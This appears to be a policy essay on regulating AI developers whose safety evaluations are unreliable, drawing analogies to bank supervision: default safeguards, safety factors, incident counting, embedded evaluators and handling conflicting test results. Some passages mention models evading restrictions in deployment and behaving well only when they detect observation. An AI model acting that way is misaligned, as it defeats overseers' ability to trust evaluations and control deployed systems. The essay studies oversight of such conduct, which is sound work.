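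No one seems to have published a proposal for graduated remedies aimed specifically at a developer whose evaluations have proved unreliable. Thomas's lighter sanctions are for borderline models and repeat offenders, and the supervisors Wills describes respond to risks in general. Mehta's tables would correct one kind of biased figure, but under them the developer would never lose the right to assess itself.

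### No capital and no standard method

Extra capital covers a loss whatever caused it. If a supervisor makes a bank hold another EUR 40 million because its estimate of loss given default looks doubtful, that capital can still absorb losses if the estimate of the probability of default turns out to be wrong. An AI safeguard, however, may cover only the danger its designers had in mind. A filter that blocks requests for malware does nothing when a model misbehaves during an ordinary task. Mehta adds that a central bank can lend to the financial system if its buffers fail, whereas nobody could do the equivalent after a misaligned AI system had spread.

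Some safeguards limit harm even from causes nobody foresaw. A developer can admit 1,000 users instead of a million, cut a model off from the internet, or make sure it can shut the model down within minutes. When a regulator doubts a test, it should prefer these broad limits to a filter for one kind of request. These limits are still weaker than capital, because they reduce the damage without paying for it. Limits on customers also do nothing about accidents during a company's own tests, such as the Hugging Face attack.

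The lack of an agreed standard method seems a more serious problem at first. A bank supervisor can tell a bank to use the standard risk weights, but AI developers don't agree on what they are measuring. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that many developers assess how much risk a model adds to a baseline but choose different baselines. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's policy had two thresholds for cyber capabilities, Google DeepMind's had one and Anthropic's had none.

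Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold for each risk and a shared way of measuring it. They calculate the expected harm from cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success, then compare the totals with and without AI. Their inputs are very uncertain. For example, their 90% confidence interval for the yearly global damage from cybercrime runs from USD 100 billion to USD 1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

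However, a fallback can be a poor measurement as long as it is cautious enough. The ECB only had to believe that its 45% floor for doubtful LGD estimates met that standard. An AI regulator could similarly treat a model as if it had crossed the threshold and apply the corresponding safeguards. This would impose unnecessary safeguards on some harmless models, but it would also work for biological risks, where a better measurement may be years away. The regulator would still need to know that the default safeguards worked, but it could test those separately.

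### Rare failures and short product cycles

A bank supervisor can check a VaR model against results from 250 trading days a year, but nobody can wait for several AI catastrophes to find out whether a developer's tests were accurate.

Regulators could count lesser failures instead. In a November 2026 lawsuit, California described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the allegation is right, there are enough incidents to make comparisons between models or over time. The EU code also gives near misses as an example of a reason for a developer to revise its report on a model's risks.

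A regulator could go further and make developers predict these failures. If a developer predicted that its model would evade a restriction twice in every million sessions, it should see about 20 cases in 10 million sessions. If monitoring found 60, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference, and the regulator would have a reason to multiply the developer's next prediction by 3.

The count is useful only if the developer searches thoroughly for failures. A company that searched half as hard might report half as many and get a smaller factor. ANZ lost its permission a month after reporting its own error. An AI regulator that treated every reported incident as grounds for punishment would soon receive fewer reports. Minor failures may also be a poor guide to severe ones, particularly if a model behaves well whenever it detects that it is being observed. The regulator would therefore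 have to rely on default safeguards for the worst risks.

Speed is another difficulty. Banks in the ECB's review often had 12 to 18 months to repair a model. If an AI developer releases a model every four months, a 15-month deadline would let it release three more before the repair was due.

The remedy should therefore apply to the developer and its test, not to a single model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a similar proposal to regulate the developer as a company. If an inspector found a cyber test faulty, the safety factor would carry over to every later model until the developer repaired the test. The deadline could be the next release. A developer that needed six months for the repair could take them without exposing the public to the risk of a new model in the meantime.

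The supervisor would have to be quick too. An ECB investigation took about 30 weeks, by which time this developer would have released another model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a check on the finished model also comes too late for failures that arise during development. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to work inside the company. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives them the job of verifying or falsifying the developer's safety claims. A falsified claim would be a good equivalent of an inspection finding.

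OpenAI started a version of this in November 2026 with Apollo, METR and two other organisations. Critics think the access is too narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an AI safety researcher said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such work had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme but said it fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

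Even with better access, evaluators would need someone to act on their findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for outside accountability as a backstop when a company responds inadequately to a serious concern. A regulator with a graduated scale of remedies could provide that accountability.

### Models that nobody can recall

A bank supervisor can always raise a requirement later, but an AI regulator can do so only while the developer controls the model. Thomas reports that in 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, and lifted them after informal negotiations. The measure was improvised, but it shows that a government can get a hosted model withdrawn. But once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards.

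For these models, the regulator has to use its strictest remedy before release. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor for the type of access. The factor is 1 for a public model on the developer's servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and potentially more than 1 for published weights. A regulator could vary the safety margin in the same way. If the factor were 1.5 for hosted models and 2 for published weights, the developer that measured 5 hours could offer its model online without the extra safeguard but couldn't publish the weights.

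This reply is sound but incomplete. It gives the regulator one decision where a bank supervisor has many, and it can't help if a developer in another country publishes the weights. Thomas would bar American companies from using open-weight models that aren't on an official register. That might control most business use, but it wouldn't stop a determined individual.

### Who decides when the tests disagree?

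Suppose the threshold is 8 hours. The developer measures 5, a national institute measures 9 and an international body measures 7. Only the institute would conclude that the model has crossed the threshold.

A rule for combining the results has to balance two kinds of error. Assume that each test has a 30% chance of missing a real crossing and a 10% chance of a false alarm, and that their errors are independent:

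| The model counts as over the threshold if | Chance of missing a real crossing | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The developer says so | 30% | 10% |
| At least two of the three say so | 22% | 3% |
| Any one of the three says so | 3% | 27% |

A majority vote reduces false alarms a lot but still misses a fifth of the dangerous models. If missing one is much worse than a false alarm, a single adverse result should be enough to trigger temporary safeguards while the testers find out why they disagree. The advantage shrinks if all three testers use the same tasks, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

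A national authority should make the final decision, since it has the legal power and the courts can review its actions. Thomas offers a workable chain of appeal, from the industry body's board to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. The safeguards should stay in force during an appeal, or a developer could wait until it had replaced the model and the dispute no longer mattered.

The international body would do better to set the testing method, as the Basel Committee does for banks. Thomas reports Google's suggestion that each country test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. This would save much duplicate work, but a country that profits from a developer's success may be tempted to test its models leniently. Any authority should therefore be able to impose stricter limits in its own market, which is feasible for hosted models.

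### Should doubt count as crossing the threshold?

The case for counting doubt is that missing safeguards could do much more harm than unnecessary ones. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost a developer USD 50 million, and missing safeguards would cause USD 950 million of harm on average if the model had crossed the threshold. The safeguards are then worth having if the chance of a crossing exceeds 5%. A regulator could therefore justify requiring them when it couldn't rule out a crossing with reasonable confidence, even if it thought one unlikely.

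The 5% break-even chance depends heavily on the estimate of harm. It would be 34% if the harm were USD 95 million and about 0.5% if the harm were USD 9.5 billion. The argument is strongest for dangers such as biological weapons, where even a low estimate of the harm is very large.

If doubt about a model's safety counts against its developer, the developer has a reason to pay for better tests. Otherwise, the developer benefits from a test that nobody can interpret, because the regulator can't prove that the model is dangerous. Mehta's scheme encourages better testing without anyone having to find a fault. It adds up the hours that experts have spent attacking the model, gives more weight to independent experts with deep access, and requires stricter controls for models with a low total.

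But if any doubt were enough to place a model over a threshold, nearly every model would count as over every threshold. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that, according to companies and outside evaluators, evaluation science is far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems behave as intended. With nearly every model over them, the thresholds would no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones, and developers would have little reason to test.

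It would be better to count doubt only when someone has documented a specific fault, such as cheating, leaked answers or broken tasks, and correcting it could plausibly push the result over the threshold. A developer that measured 30 minutes against a threshold of 8 hours shouldn't face new restrictions because a few tasks were faulty, but one that measured 5 hours on a test with 30% of its tasks broken probably should.

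The safeguards would apply until the developer repaired the test or an independent tester got a usable result. That is a light burden if the repair takes a month. But if nobody knows how to build a better test, the developer can't end the safeguards itself. The regulator should then have to renew them at fixed intervals and give its reasons each time, so that a temporary default doesn't become permanent through neglect.
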